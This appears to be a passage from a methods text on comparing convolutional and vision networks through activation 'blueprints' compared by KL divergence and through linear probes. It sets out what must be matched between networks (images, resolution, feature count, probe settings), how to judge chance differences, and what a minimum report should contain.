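Some comparisons don't train a probe at all. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured whether images of one concept produce similar activations in ResNet-50 and in MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier. They took the activations just before the final layer, averaged them over 100 images of a concept and divided by the total, so that each channel had a share and the shares added up to 1. They call this average pattern a blueprint. For a new image with shares P and a blueprint with shares Q, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler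 divergence:

D = Σ_k P_k log(P_k / Q_k)

It is zero if the two patterns are identical and grows as they diverge.

In both networks, images of cats, dogs and cars were closest to their own blueprints, and the cat blueprint was more similar to the dog blueprint than to the car blueprint. Images of rangoli, a South Asian form of floor decoration, and images from microscopes varied much more among themselves. Neither concept is an ImageNet class, and the networks' predictions for these images were also more scattered. The five most common predictions covered 37 to 63 per cent of them, compared with 89 to 99 per cent of the images of cats, dogs and cars.

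Ponde and colleagues also tested shifts within a concept. Photographs of Turkish roads were further from a blueprint of Indian roads than other photographs of Indian roads, but photographs of sleeping and standing cats were about equally close to a blueprint of sleeping cats. Ponde and colleagues propose such comparisons as a check before using a network in a new environment.

The check can detect that images are unusual for the network, but it has not been shown to detect unreliable performance, because Ponde and colleagues did not test whether the networks made more mistakes on the Turkish roads. The two sets of road photographs also came from different collections, so cameras or image processing could account for some of the distance. A wide spread does not mean that a concept is hard to decode, since rangoli images could differ greatly from each other and still all lie on one side of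 a boundary.

A small divergence is also ambiguous. Suppose one channel has a share of 1 per cent for every standing cat and 0.5 per cent for every sleeping cat, while the other channels keep the same proportions. The divergence is only about 0.002, yet a threshold on that channel separates the two poses without error. The similar distances for sleeping and standing cats therefore don't show that the networks ignore pose. Training a probe to distinguish the two poses would test this directly.

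### What has to match between two networks

A difference between two probe scores can come from the networks or from how they were tested, so researchers can attribute it to the networks only if four features of the test match.

When two networks are compared, their probes should be trained and tested on the same images with the same labels. Otherwise one set may contain larger objects or more helpful backgrounds. Even identical images can give one network an advantage if they are more like its training data than the other's, so a comparison between a scene network and an object network should include photographs of both scenes and objects.

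**Resolution.** In the driving scenes, a pedestrian 30 metres away measures 49 by 92 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, but about 12 by 23 if a model first shrinks the frame to 480 pixels wide. A low score might reflect this shrinking more than anything the network learned. The size of the layer's maps also matters, especially for scores that depend on outlines. InternVL3.5 processes large images as separate tiles, while the other driving models take in the whole frame, so the better scores of Ovis2.5's encoder can't be credited to its training alone.

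**Feature count.** Probes on a wide layer and a narrow one are not comparable, whether the layers come from different networks or from different depths of the same network. Researchers can therefore reduce both layers to the same number of values. They commonly keep the directions with the most variance, but this may discard a concept that is readable but contributes little variance. Random combinations of channels avoid that bias, provided that researchers average over several draws. Any reduction loses information, so researchers should also score the full layers.

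The same penalty on large probe weights is stricter for a network with small activations. Theodoridis and colleagues rescaled the activations at every layer for a related reason, after finding that their variances differed a great deal. Each network also needs the same search over probe settings, with the choice made on validation images, because one fixed setting can suit one network better than the other.

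Even when all four are matched, a difference between two networks can arise by chance. Suppose that, on 100 test images, network A's probe is right and B's wrong on 12 images, and the reverse happens on 4. A leads by 8 percentage points, but if the two probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Results also vary between training runs. Comparing one ResNet with one VGG can show that those two networks differ, but a claim about the architectures needs several separately trained copies of each.

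### A minimum report

A reader can judge a comparison between two networks only if the report gives at least the following:

1. The architecture, training data and training task of each network, and how many separately trained copies were tested.
2. The layer chosen in each network and the reason for choosing it, with the input size, map size, number of channels and method of pooling.
3. The source of the probe images, the number with and without each concept, and how strongly the concepts correlate with each other and with the networks' classes.
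4. The number of values each probe received, and the scores both before and after any reduction to a common number.
5. The kind of probe, its penalty, the scaling of the activations and the settings tried for each network.
6. A score for each concept next to the chance level and the score of an untrained copy, with the uncertainty of the difference between the networks.
7. For any claim about what the networks use, the results of the same intervention on both.

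Researchers sometimes can't compare two networks under fully matched conditions. For example, one network may accept only small images, and shrinking the images for the other may remove the advantage that matters in practice. Researchers can still compare the complete systems as people would use them, but they can't tell whether training, architecture or resolution caused a difference in the results.
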